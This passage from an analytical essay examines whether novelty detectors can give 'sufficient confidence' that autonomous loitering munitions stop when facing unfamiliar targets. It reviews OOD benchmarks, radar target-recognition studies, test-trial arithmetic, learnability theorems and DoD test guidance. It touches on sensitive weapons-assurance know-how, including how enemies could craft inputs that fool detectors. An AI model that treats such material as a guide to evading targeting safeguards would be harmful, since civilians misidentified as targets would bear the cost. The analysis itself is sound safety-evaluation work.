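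Some researchers define FPR95 differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold to catch 95% of novel images and defines FPR95 as the share of familiar images that the detector then flags by mistake. A contractor's reported FPR95 of 40% could therefore mean that the munition misses two in five unfamiliar vehicles, or that it catches nearly all of them but breaks off two in five ordinary attacks. Every FPR95 below is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses.

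### Novel images close to the training data

Researchers use OpenOOD, a public benchmark, to compare detectors under common rules. Its largest test uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the familiar data and divides the novel images into "near" and "far". In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near images differ from the training images only in the type of object they show, while far images also differ obviously in style. For the munition, an unfamiliar lorry filmed by the usual camera in the usual terrain would be near, and a screen full of static would be far.

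Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, including most of the families of score that a munition might use. These are some of their AUROC figures for ResNet-50, a widely used recognition network:

| Novelty score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% |
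| ASH, which trims the features before computing an energy score | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH seems to have nearly solved the detection of far images, but it still ranks a near image and a familiar one in the wrong order more than one time in five.

Part of this gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues built the test. ImageNet's categories are so varied that the researchers could not easily decide which novel images were close to them, so they sorted the datasets by how badly detectors did. On two smaller benchmarks, which they sorted by content, the softmax score's gap was much smaller or reversed. It reached 88.0% on near images and 90.7% on far ones with CIFAR-10, and 80.3% and 77.8% with CIFAR-100. Near images are often harder, but a designer cannot tell how hard a novel object will be to detect just by judging by eye how closely it resembles familiar ones.

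No method performed best in every test, and a method that works on one network can fail on another. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ASH had an average AUROC of 45.4% on the Swin-T network, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a similar problem with the Mahalanobis distance. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of novel images that resemble familiar ones, it missed 31.3% of the novel images with one network and 58.2% with another, even though the second network was better at recognizing familiar objects.

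Müller and Hein traced much of the problem to the length of the feature vectors. With the weaker networks, an image that produced a short vector got a low novelty score whatever it showed. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, so the detector often accepted them as familiar. This is alarming because mud on a camera lens might produce a similar image. Scaling every vector to the same length largely fixed the problem. With scaling and a strong network, the miss rate on NINCO fell to 18.4%, the lowest reported at the time.

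### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Results have improved a little further since. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, paired a large recognition model called EVA02-L with 21 detectors and reported the lowest miss rate on each dataset:

| Novel images | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
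| ImageNet-OOD, objects from outside the 1,000 categories | 18.8% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard, 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, objects that annotators had mistaken for known ones | 65.0% |

In 2023, Textures was in the far group and NINCO in the near group, but with this model Textures is harder to detect than NINCO.

The table somewhat overstates how well a munition's detector would perform, because the best detector changes from row to row. A version of the Mahalanobis distance did best on NINCO, and a score that combines features with logits did best on SSB-hard. A munition has to carry one detector, or one fixed combination, and its designers have to choose before they know what kind of unfamiliar input it will meet. The table also understates performance on some of the older datasets, because they contain stray pictures of known objects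 and a detector that correctly accepts one is scored as having missed an unfamiliar input. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD have less of this problem because their makers inspected the images.

The last row is the most worrying. Rozumnyi and colleagues built that dataset from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, such as a fish called a Denison barb that someone had labelled an electric ray. Annotators reviewed 2,597 doubtful images and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 categories. Human checkers had already accepted these images under the wrong labels, so they are harder than a random sample of unfamiliar objects. But a drilling truck that a trained person could take for a launcher is this kind of object. The best pairing of a conventional classifier with one of the 21 detectors still missed 64.4% of the images. With only 655 images, sampling error could move that figure by up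 to four percentage points, which would still leave it above 60%.

Much of this difficulty doesn't show up in AUROC. The best AUROC on the new dataset was 84.2%, about the same as the 83.3% on an older one called IN1k-OOD, but the lowest miss rate was 65.0% on the new dataset and 48.2% on IN1k-OOD.

Detectors that compare images with words did better, but only when given the right words. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that link images and language. With negative labels drawn from a general dictionary and chosen to be unlike the known categories, the models missed an average of 74.6% of the novel images. The researchers then asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known category, and the average fell to 58.6%. The best single result was 51.2%, from SigLIP2 with both lists. A weapon's designers would therefore gain by listing "drilling truck" and "crane lorry" as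 alternatives to "launcher", but the detector would still miss about half of the hardest cases. SigLIP2 missed only 6.0% when the researchers supplied the true names of all the novel objects, which no designer would have.

Researchers can also get impressive figures by tuning a detector on the kind of novelty they will test it on. To measure this effect, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors on half of the images in a novel dataset and tested them on the other half, which is close to common practice. They then fitted the same detectors on other novel datasets and tested them on one not used in the fitting. On ImageNet, a detector fitted to the full set of features scored an AUROC of 98.9% the first way and 91.7% the second, compared with 89.1% for an untuned score. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the untuned score's 80.8%.

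The detector had mostly learned to recognize a dataset rather than novelty. Lee and Kang found one safe exception, tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset. If a weapons programme fitted its detector on pictures of tractors from one test range and tested it on more pictures from that range, it could report a nearly perfect score for a detector that would do worse than an untuned one against ambulances.

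### Radar and aerial imagery

The studies closest to weapons mostly use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes collected along an aircraft's path. The standard dataset, MSTAR, dates from the late 1990s and shows ten vehicles, including the T-72 tank, a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, a military lorry and a bulldozer. Another dataset, SAMPLE, pairs some of MSTAR's measured images with simulated images of the same vehicles.

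*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained a recognition model on seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicles and treated the other three as novel, which resembles meeting a new vehicle under the usual conditions. Detection of the held-out vehicles improved markedly as the model got more examples of each known one, but detection of other novel radar images, such as simulated vehicles on different backgrounds, hardly changed. A military with many images of each known enemy vehicle might therefore get better at detecting unfamiliar vehicles but not unfamiliar surroundings.

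In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025), Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, study confusers, which is what radar engineers call vehicles outside the target list. They trained groups of networks to recognize ten target types and reject three confusers, then tested them on confusers the networks had never seen. Because real radar images are expensive to collect, most of the training images were simulated, with between 0 and 250 measured ones added.

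Their method of choosing the threshold would not suit a weapon. They chose the value that maximized the share of confusers caught minus the share of targets wrongly rejected. Calculating that value requires examples of the confusers. The method also treats missing a confuser and rejecting a target as equally bad, which few commanders would accept if the confuser might be an ambulance.

A deeper problem with MSTAR is that the ground around each type of vehicle is evidently distinctive enough to identify it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every image, where the vehicle is, and retrained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Shaya did not test novelty detectors, but researchers who hold out three MSTAR vehicles also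 hold out the ground those vehicles stood on, so a detector could score well by responding to unfamiliar ground instead of unfamiliar vehicles.

For aircraft, *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) uses a simpler radar signal, a one-dimensional profile of the echoes along the line of sight. The researchers trained the network on nine aircraft types, held out three, and got an AUROC of 90.5%. Jamming was present throughout, but the network had trained on the same kind of jamming, so only the held-out aircraft were unfamiliar. At the chosen threshold, the system accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft, so it raised very few false alarms. A threshold that lenient normally lets through more unknown aircraft than the customary 5% false-alarm setting.

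There is less evidence from aerial images. *HOpenCls* (2025) tests detectors on images that record many wavelengths of light, including a drone survey of farmland in China, with some types of crop and ground cover held out. On that survey, some standard scores, including softmax, rejected too few of the unknown types, and others, including energy, rejected too much. Results for new crops are weak evidence about new vehicles, but they suggest that a score may behave differently on data from other sensors than on photographs.

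None of these studies held out a decoy, and none used thermal infrared images, although infrared seekers are common on missiles. A decoy would be an odd test anyway, because it is designed to look like a known target, and a novelty detector is poorly suited to catching a good one.

### Known vehicles in new conditions

Most of the results so far concern new types of object. A weapon will probably encounter these less often than known types in unfamiliar conditions, such as a launcher in snow or seen from an unusual angle.

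Shaya measured how such changes affect recognition, using ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five settings. A network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil correctly classified 96.8% of new images from those settings, but 22.8% of images from a factory area, a town and woodland. Blanking out the surroundings raised the latter figure to 30.8%, so the new backgrounds had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained.

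The radar's downward viewing angle mattered almost as much. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya also tested a case that seems likely in practice, in which the library has images of most vehicles at the relevant angle but lacks them for a few. Filling part of a library this way can make the remaining gaps more dangerous. When the nearest training images of those few vehicles were 45 degrees away, the network recognized them only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had images at the test angle. It usually misidentified them as one of the vehicles that had images at that angle.

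A detector ought to be most useful in these conditions, but its benchmark score can fall if it flags them. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of their ImageNet test that added blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings and other renderings of the known objects, and newly collected photographs. They counted all of these as familiar because a blurry dog is still a dog. The detectors flagged many of the altered images, so AUROC on near images fell by more than ten points for most detectors, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for the softmax score.

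This may be useful in a weapon, though Zhang and colleagues regard it as a fault. In the same test, the network's accuracy on everything that counted as familiar fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, so it misclassified many of the altered images. If a munition's model recognizes vehicles in towns 22% of the time, the commander would surely want the detector to raise a flag over every town, even though each vehicle there belongs to a known type. But if the model recognizes vehicles well in snow, flagging every snowy image would only lose valid targets. A benchmark that fixes in advance which changes count as novel cannot separate these cases, because whether an image should be flagged depends on how well the particular model performs under that change.

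*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) draws the distinction more clearly for radar. Its test images include two known MSTAR vehicles seen from a much steeper angle, photographs of small objects processed to resemble radar data, and pure noise. The vehicle images are the only ones in which the conditions change but the objects do not. A detector that caught the small objects and the noise could still miss the vehicles at the steeper angle, which a munition might have at the start of a dive.

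Sensor faults are another kind of changed condition. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) tested a detector on unmanned boats and submarines by adding noise to their sensor readings. The detector did consistently well on three of the vessels. On a fourth, Mariner, it raised false alarms on about 13% of normal readings when the noise was slight and the threshold was set to catch 95% of noisy readings. The test used navigation data, but subtle faults are likely to be harder to catch in images of targets too.

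### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A flag helps the commander only if it tends to appear when the recognition model is wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the usual tests for neglecting this, as Guérin and colleagues do. It points out that four research fields try to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and baselines. Much of this work assumes that failures come from new types of object. Jaeger and colleagues consider that unrealistic for most applications, since a classifier also fails on known objects in changed conditions. When they compared methods on all the sources of failure together, the simple softmax score did best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods that had beaten it on narrower tests.

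That is plausible, because a model that is unsure of its label is more likely to be wrong, whether or not the object is new. The result also means a programme that chooses a detector by its OpenOOD ranking might pick a worse one for the directive's purposes.

Li and colleagues conclude from failures such as the dog labelled a truck that detectors using features or logits test for the wrong thing. Feature-based detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those seen in training, and logit-based detectors measure how unsure the model is about which known label to give. Neither measurement establishes whether the image comes from a different source than the training data, and Li and colleagues argue that adjusting the scores cannot fix this.

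Li and colleagues found that, across 14 networks, scores based on logits missed more than 60% of novel images on average at a 5% false alarm rate. On photographs of striped patterns, every method they tried did about as well as chance. To estimate how well any detector could do with a network's features, they trained a simple classifier on both familiar and novel examples, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network, it fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on difficult images. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, because their classifier could only draw a straight boundary through the features and a more flexible one might have separated more of the images.

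They also show that a popular remedy, training a network to be unsure about a large set of odd images, improved detection of most new object types but cut the network's accuracy on known objects in changed conditions by more than ten percentage points. A munition trained this way might be better at rejecting tractors but worse at recognizing a launcher in fog. More generally, engineers design recognition models to give the same answer when the lighting or an object's position changes, and the better they succeed, the less trace of the change is left for a detector to find.

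Defenders of novelty detection can fairly reply that the criticism applies most to networks trained only to tell a short list of categories apart. Developers now start from models trained on very large and varied image collections, which learn features that no short list would have required. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance to such a model, DINOv3, with no labels and no further training. The AUROC averaged between 98% and 99% across nine pairings of standard datasets. On the hardest pairing, it rose from 86.4% with the smallest version of the model to 97.0% with the largest. Müller and Hein's work also supports the defenders, because a failure that had looked fundamental turned out to have a one-line fix.

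Li and colleagues concede that broad training helps, but question whether it helps enough. The results on Fi-ImageNet-1k partly support both sides. SigLIP2 missed only 6.0% of those images when the researchers supplied the right names, so its features contain the information needed to separate nearly all of them from known objects. Without the names, it missed more than half. The model can tell a drilling truck from a launcher, but the detector has to be told to look for drilling trucks. These results seem to me to refute Li and colleagues' main point for most things, but not for the nearest lookalikes.

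Radar models may also lag behind models for photographs. In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X, a model trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more than a network trained on ordinary photographs did. It was right only 16.8% of the time when the setting changed. These tests measured recognition, not detection. SARATR-X's training set was also tiny compared with DINOv3's, so the same approach might work if someone collected far more radar data.

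### Inputs made to look familiar

None of these tests used novel images meant to fool the detector. An enemy would want to fool it, and could do so by altering a novel input so that the detector scores it as familiar. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can easily defeat existing methods, and that adding a detector gives them another component to attack.

*RODEO* (2025) reports that a detector without special protection had an AUROC of 93.1% on small photographs, which fell to zero when the researchers deliberately altered the test images. An AUROC of zero means that the detector rated every novel image as more familiar than every familiar one. A detector trained to resist such changes scored 87.4% on unaltered images and 70.2% on altered ones. The training greatly improved performance on altered images, though not to the original level, and somewhat reduced it on unaltered ones.

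These results are worst cases because the researchers changed image files directly, whereas an enemy has to change a real vehicle that the munition sees from a moving viewpoint in shifting light. But even less precise changes can make a measured miss rate misleading. An FPR95 of 16.9% is an average over thousands of images that nobody selected to evade the detector. If an enemy finds one appearance that the detector misses and gives it to every vehicle, the miss rate for those vehicles approaches 100%, even though the benchmark figure is correct. The benchmark figure is therefore best read as a miss rate for unfamiliar inputs that occur by accident.

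### An illustration with 1,000 engagements

Suppose that a military carries out 1,000 engagements, 50 of them in novel conditions, and that the munition makes one decision per engagement with the detector's threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. If the detector has an FPR95 of 40%, it fails to flag 20 of the 50 novel engagements and wrongly flags about 48 of the 950 familiar ones. This example is not a forecast, because the number 50 is invented and the miss rates come from tests on photographs of everyday things.

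| FPR95 | Basis | Novel, not flagged | Novel, flagged | Familiar, flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Assumed | 20 | 30 | 48 | 39% |
| 16.9% | Best on NINCO, 2026 | 8 | 42 | 48 | 47% |
| 33.1% | Best on SSB-hard, 2026 | 17 | 33 | 48 | 41% |
| 51.2% | Best on Fi-ImageNet-1k, 2026 | 26 | 24 | 48 | 34% |

The number of unflagged engagements falls from 20 to about 8 with the 2026 figure for NINCO. It rises to 26 with the figure for the hardest lookalikes, which means the detector misses slightly more than it catches. The number of false alarms stays at 48 in every row because it is set by the threshold. Nearly half of the flags would be false even if the detector missed nothing, and an operator who sees that many false alarms may start approving flagged engagements without checking them.

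An unflagged engagement may not result in a wrongful strike. The model might correctly label an unfamiliar lorry as something it should not attack, or recognize a launcher despite the snow. The model can also make mistakes in familiar engagements. If it is wrong in 1% of them, that adds nine or ten mistakes, which a detector that measures only unfamiliarity is not designed to flag.

The number of engagements left unflagged depends as much on how many occur in novel conditions, which is an assumed figure, as on the detector's measured FPR95. If the military moves to a new theatre and 300 of the 1,000 engagements occur in novel conditions, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% leaves 120 of them unflagged, and even one with an FPR95 of 16.9% leaves about 51.

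## What testing can and cannot establish

Directive 3000.09 calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stop or seek operator input when it should, which is less than proof. The miss rates researchers report for photographs cannot provide that confidence, so testers have to collect evidence on the weapon itself. For the loitering munition with a camera and a novelty detector, they could try to verify three claims.

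| Claim | Example of a test | Evidence that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping mechanism works when something triggers it | Inject an artificial flag during a dive and time the turn | Code inspection, deliberate faults and repeated trials on the finished weapon |
| The trigger fires under listed conditions | Fly out of the box, jam the receiver, show the camera a drilling truck | Tests of every listed condition, including borderline cases and combinations |
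| The trigger fires under conditions nobody listed | Show the camera objects that an outside team chose without telling the designers | A random sample of the unfamiliar situations that occur in use |

Testers can establish fairly well how reliable the stopping mechanism is. They can inject an artificial flag in every state from search to terminal flight and check that the munition turns away in time. Because the flag is artificial, testers don't have to foresee what would cause a real one. They can also switch off the detector in mid-flight to see whether the munition continues its attack.

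Listed conditions take more work to test, but the test plan is finite. A geofence test can be nearly conclusive, because the code does the same thing every time. A test with a drilling truck is weaker evidence, because the detector may flag the truck from one angle and accept it from another. Testers therefore have to repeat it at many distances and in different light.

A test plan cannot specify unlisted conditions, because writing a condition down adds it to the list. For example, a munition that flags drilling trucks might still accept a folded fairground ride on a trailer as a target. To sample such objects, testers need a method that does not depend on what the designers imagined.

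Testers need evidence about unlisted conditions only if "unable to do so" is read in its stricter sense, which requires a weapon to stop even if nothing on board detects the problem.

### How many trials a miss rate needs

Suppose testers show the munition n unfamiliar objects and that it misses each one with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the n at which this chance falls to 5%:

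(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Rounded up to whole trials, n is 299 for p = 1% and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. It is approximately 3 / p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% describes the test of 299 trials, which a munition with a miss rate of 1% or more would complete without a miss at most one time in twenty. A programme that failed and kept trying with new test objects could still pass by luck. If the true miss rate were 1%, ten attempts at the full test would give about a 40% chance of at least one clean run, so reviewers need to see the failed runs too.

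To have a good chance of passing, the detector also needs a true miss rate well below the target rate. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss, and one with a rate of 0.1% would have a 74% chance. Current detectors miss far more often. At 16.9%, the best published miss rate on the NINCO photographs, a munition would have only about a 2% chance of getting through even 20 objects without a miss. Testers can therefore expose a poor detector in few trials, but they need hundreds to confirm a good one.

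A detector that flagged everything would pass all these tests, so testers need a similar run of familiar targets to measure false alarms. They also need independent trials. Ten photographs of each of 30 vehicles make 300 images, but if the detector tends to catch or miss all ten photographs of a vehicle, the testers effectively have 30 trials. A run with no misses then rules out only miss rates above about 9.5%.

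### Sampling what a war will contain

The p in the formula is an average over the population the testers sampled. Suppose all 299 objects are farm machines and the munition flags every one. If a tenth of the unfamiliar vehicles in the war zone are ambulances of a type that the munition always fails to flag, its true miss rate there is at least 10%. The test result applies only to farm machines. Academic benchmarks have the same weakness. *AP-OOD* (2026), which presents a new detector, concedes that good results on particular datasets may not indicate general ability, because "a large portion of plausible OOD inputs remains untested".

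Testers with a random sample can estimate how much it leaves out. If 30 of the 299 objects are the only one of their kind in the sample, the chance that the next object is of a kind absent from the sample is about 30 / 299, or 10%, by the Good-Turing formula, which I. J. Good published in 1953. But nobody can draw a random sample from a war that has not started. A peacetime survey of the roads would find local ambulances and drilling trucks, but not burnt-out buses or family cars with mattresses tied to the roof.

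An adaptive enemy violates the sampling assumption more severely, because it chooses inputs after learning how the munition responds. By the same arithmetic, if the detector misses 1% of possible decoys and the enemy tries 299 unrelated designs, there is a 95% chance that the detector will miss at least one, which the enemy can then copy by the hundreds. Trying designs in battle would be slow, but an enemy that recovered an intact munition could test them in a workshop. The directive calls for weapons that can cope with adaptive adversaries, so testers cannot ignore this case.

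### What learning theory rules out

A test measures how one detector performs on one sample, while learning theorists ask whether any training method could reliably produce a good detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied methods that train a detector only on familiar examples and then apply it to an unknown mixture of familiar and novel inputs. They define a world as one source of familiar inputs paired with one source of novel inputs. They call detection learnable for a set of worlds if a single method, given more and more familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available detector in every world, at a rate that holds for all of them.

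If the set includes every possible world, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors divide inputs in the same way. The difficulty comes from overlap between familiar and novel inputs, such as blurred images that could show either a launcher or a drilling truck. The best detector accepts these images if all inputs are familiar and flags them if all inputs are novel. For mixtures in between, the best choice depends on how common drilling trucks are, which cannot be learned from photographs of launchers.

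Fang and colleagues then ruled out overlap by assuming that no input could be both familiar and novel. They proved that detection is still not learnable when these conditions hold together:

- the available detectors have limited complexity, meaning that there is a largest number of inputs they can divide into familiar and novel in every possible way;
- for any input, at least one available detector would flag it;
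- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

Ordinary neural networks generally have limited complexity in this sense, so the result bears on real detectors.

Detection can be learned in more restricted settings. One is a finite set of possible inputs with no overlap between those to be detected and the rest, provided the available detectors include almost every way of dividing the set. A digital camera technically qualifies because it can produce only a finite number of different images. But this is little help to a designer, since even for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images is more than 24,000 digits long.

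In a more realistic setting, familiar data can come from only a finite number of possible sources, such as a fixed collection of training images. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly the best both on the familiar data and on every kind of novelty that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that this works for novel images that clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. A screen full of static would differ in both, but a drilling truck filmed by the usual camera probably would not. They advise against expecting any detector to work everywhere.

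*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, under which a detection method must eventually succeed but nobody has to know in advance how many examples it will need. The paper proves that, even under this definition, ruling out overlap between in-distribution and OOD data is not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many distributions. This result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

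Their positive results need an extra assumption, such as a known minimum gap between familiar and novel inputs. If novel inputs always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example never misses a novel input, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, the designer can work out in advance how many examples will be enough.

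However, the number of examples needed may be enormous. If inputs have only ten features and the familiar ones are spread through a region ten gaps wide in each direction, covering that region would take at least four billion examples. The assumption that a gap exists is also doubtful for a weapon, because civilian lookalikes fall inside it and enemies design decoys to close it.

These theorems concern guarantees across whole sets of possible worlds, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail in a particular place. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst cases in the proofs. A contractor who claims a general guarantee should still have to state which restriction the guarantee depends on and show that it holds where the weapon will be used.

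### Very low failure rates

Engineers reached a related limit in testing long before modern neural networks. In the early 1990s Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined a common aviation requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that met it would run about ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years.

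Fixing bugs found during testing does not help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extrapolating that trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". In a 1993 version of the argument, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote that if engineers begin with no idea how reliable a system is, and it then runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. By this reasoning, a munition that has caught 299 novel objects in a row would have about a 50% chance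 of catching the next 299.

Testing can still support a claim of a 1% or 0.1% miss rate, which takes hundreds or thousands of trials, but not a claim of one in a million, which would take about three million. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing drops from over a million years to 1.3 years.

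The munition's decision to attack is rare in this sense. Testers could replay recordings of 2,995 engagements, each 20 seconds long, in under 17 hours. It would be harder to find 2,995 independent, unfamiliar situations that resemble those of a war.

If designers combine two detectors to reach a low miss rate, testers have to run their 299 trials on the pair, because both detectors may make the same mistakes. Two detectors that each miss 10% of novel objects would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. Butler and Finelli found that assumption unjustified for separately written programs doing the same job, and it seems even less justified for detectors that receive the same image. If both accept the drilling truck because it resembles a launcher, the second detector doesn't catch the first one's mistake.

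Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Ashmore shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and warns that engineers who merely follow a standard could miss chances to reduce risk. The reliability of the munition's stopping mechanism seems a good candidate for measurement because testers can trigger the mechanism as often as they like.

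### Narrower missions and broader evidence

Commanders can reduce what testing must establish by limiting the conditions in which they use the munition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that safety claims always depend on the operating conditions that engineers have defined. If the munition flies only by day, in clear weather and over an area with few civilian vehicles, perhaps 5 engagements in 1,000 will involve novel conditions instead of 50. A detector that misses 40% of them then leaves 2 unflagged instead of 20, the same improvement as cutting the miss rate from 40% to 4% without limiting use.

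This works best for conditions that can be checked with a clock or a map. When a limit depends on recognizing a scene, a claim that the munition is safe within its conditions depends on the same detector whose reliability is in question.

Testers can also cover the listed conditions in pairs instead of testing every combination. Ten conditions with three settings each, such as low, medium and high sun, have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings from different conditions. These tests find faults that arise when two conditions occur together. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that such techniques may be inadequate for learned models, which can fail under conditions that fall between those tested.

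Testers could simulate all 59,049 combinations in about 11 hours, using 30 computers at 20 seconds per combination. But a simulation contains only the objects and effects that someone chose to model, so it mainly adds evidence about conditions already listed. It can also make a novelty detector seem better than it is. If simulated trucks look slightly artificial, the detector may flag them for that reason and then fail to flag a real truck, much as detectors in earlier studies learned to recognize a dataset instead of novelty.

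Adversarial testing is better suited to an adaptive enemy. A team searches for inputs that the munition wrongly accepts, using the result of each test to choose the next. Any miss the team finds is evidence of a weakness. A search that finds nothing does not yield a miss rate, because the team did not sample at random. Reviewers can still learn something from how long a skilled team searched and what equipment it had.

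An assurance case is a structured safety argument that combines these kinds of evidence. Its top claim might be that the munition will not strike a civilian vehicle in a certain desert area by day. Supporting claims, each with its own evidence, would cover how many unfamiliar vehicles enter the area, how often the detector catches them and how reliably the munition turns away. The argument adds no new data, but it gives reviewers a specific assumption to challenge, such as "fewer than 1% of vehicles here are of a kind absent from the training images".

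Analysts can sample from actual use only after a weapon is fielded. They would need to review a random selection of engagements that raised no flag, because reviewing only flagged engagements would never uncover a miss. Some misses may already have killed people by the time of the review.

How much of this is enough for "sufficient confidence" depends partly on the harm at stake. In the review before formal development, senior officials must verify that test plans meet "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Suppose 25 of every 1,000 engagements involve a novel object that the munition must not attack. A miss rate below 1% would mean fewer than one wrongful strike in 4,000 engagements from this cause, and a miss rate of 10% could mean one in 400. Officials might accept the 10% rate for a small warhead over open sea but reject a rate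 below 1% over a town.

A test programme can plausibly establish sufficient confidence in a weapon for a narrow mission in which it relies mainly on measured limits and encounters few unfamiliar objects. For a munition that roams over populated country against an enemy who studies it, testers could vouch for the stopping mechanism and the listed conditions, but they could not give a miss rate for anything else, so their evidence would not support a general statement that the munition complies.

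### The Pentagon's test guidance

American weapons testers gained much of their experience on aircraft and missiles. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the Air Force set up its test centre in 1951, partly to standardize testing and reduce aircraft mishaps. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that testers can describe an aircraft's limits by altitude, speed and weather. Performance usually changes smoothly within those limits, and physics explains the exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. A learned model, by contrast, may fail at scattered points throughout the conditions of interest, and usually no theory predicts where.

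The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can often use traditional statistical designs to measure the average, but they need the kind of step-by-step adversarial search described above to measure the worst case.

The guidebook also covers runtime assurance, and suggests questions for the monitor to answer in real time before it hands control to the fallback:

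- Was the system's present state rare or unknown during training?
- Is the input outside the range of the training, validation and test data?
- Is the output outside the range seen during training?
- Would a very small change in the input change the output?

The question about inputs is essentially one of novelty detection. Testers must then verify that the monitor "can reliably identify in real time" when the model is and is not dependable. The monitor has to do this in unlisted as well as listed conditions, and the guidebook gives no numerical threshold for "reliably". Testers must also check that the switch to the fallback happens in time, that the parts do not interact in harmful ways and, if the fallback is a person, that fatigue, slow responses or bias will not undermine the handover.

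The list also calls for testers to confirm that the fallback "performs the mission adequately", which makes sense for a backup autopilot but fits weapons less well. A munition that terminates an engagement has given up that part of its mission, so its testers would have to interpret "adequately" as stopping safely.

The guidebook's summary of Directive 3000.09 has a more serious gap. It mentions engagements completed "in time frames consistent with the commander's intent" but omits the geographic area and the other constraints that the department added in 2023. A tester using only the summary might check the munition's time limit but not its geographic limits.

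The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It acknowledges that opaque AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios", and it recommends runtime assurance, assurance cases, adversarial testing and automated searches for outliers and boundaries. Both guidebooks are advisory. A Department of Defense (2024) manual that took effect that December has more force because it assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its authority comes partly from Directive 3000.09.

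### The European approach to aircraft

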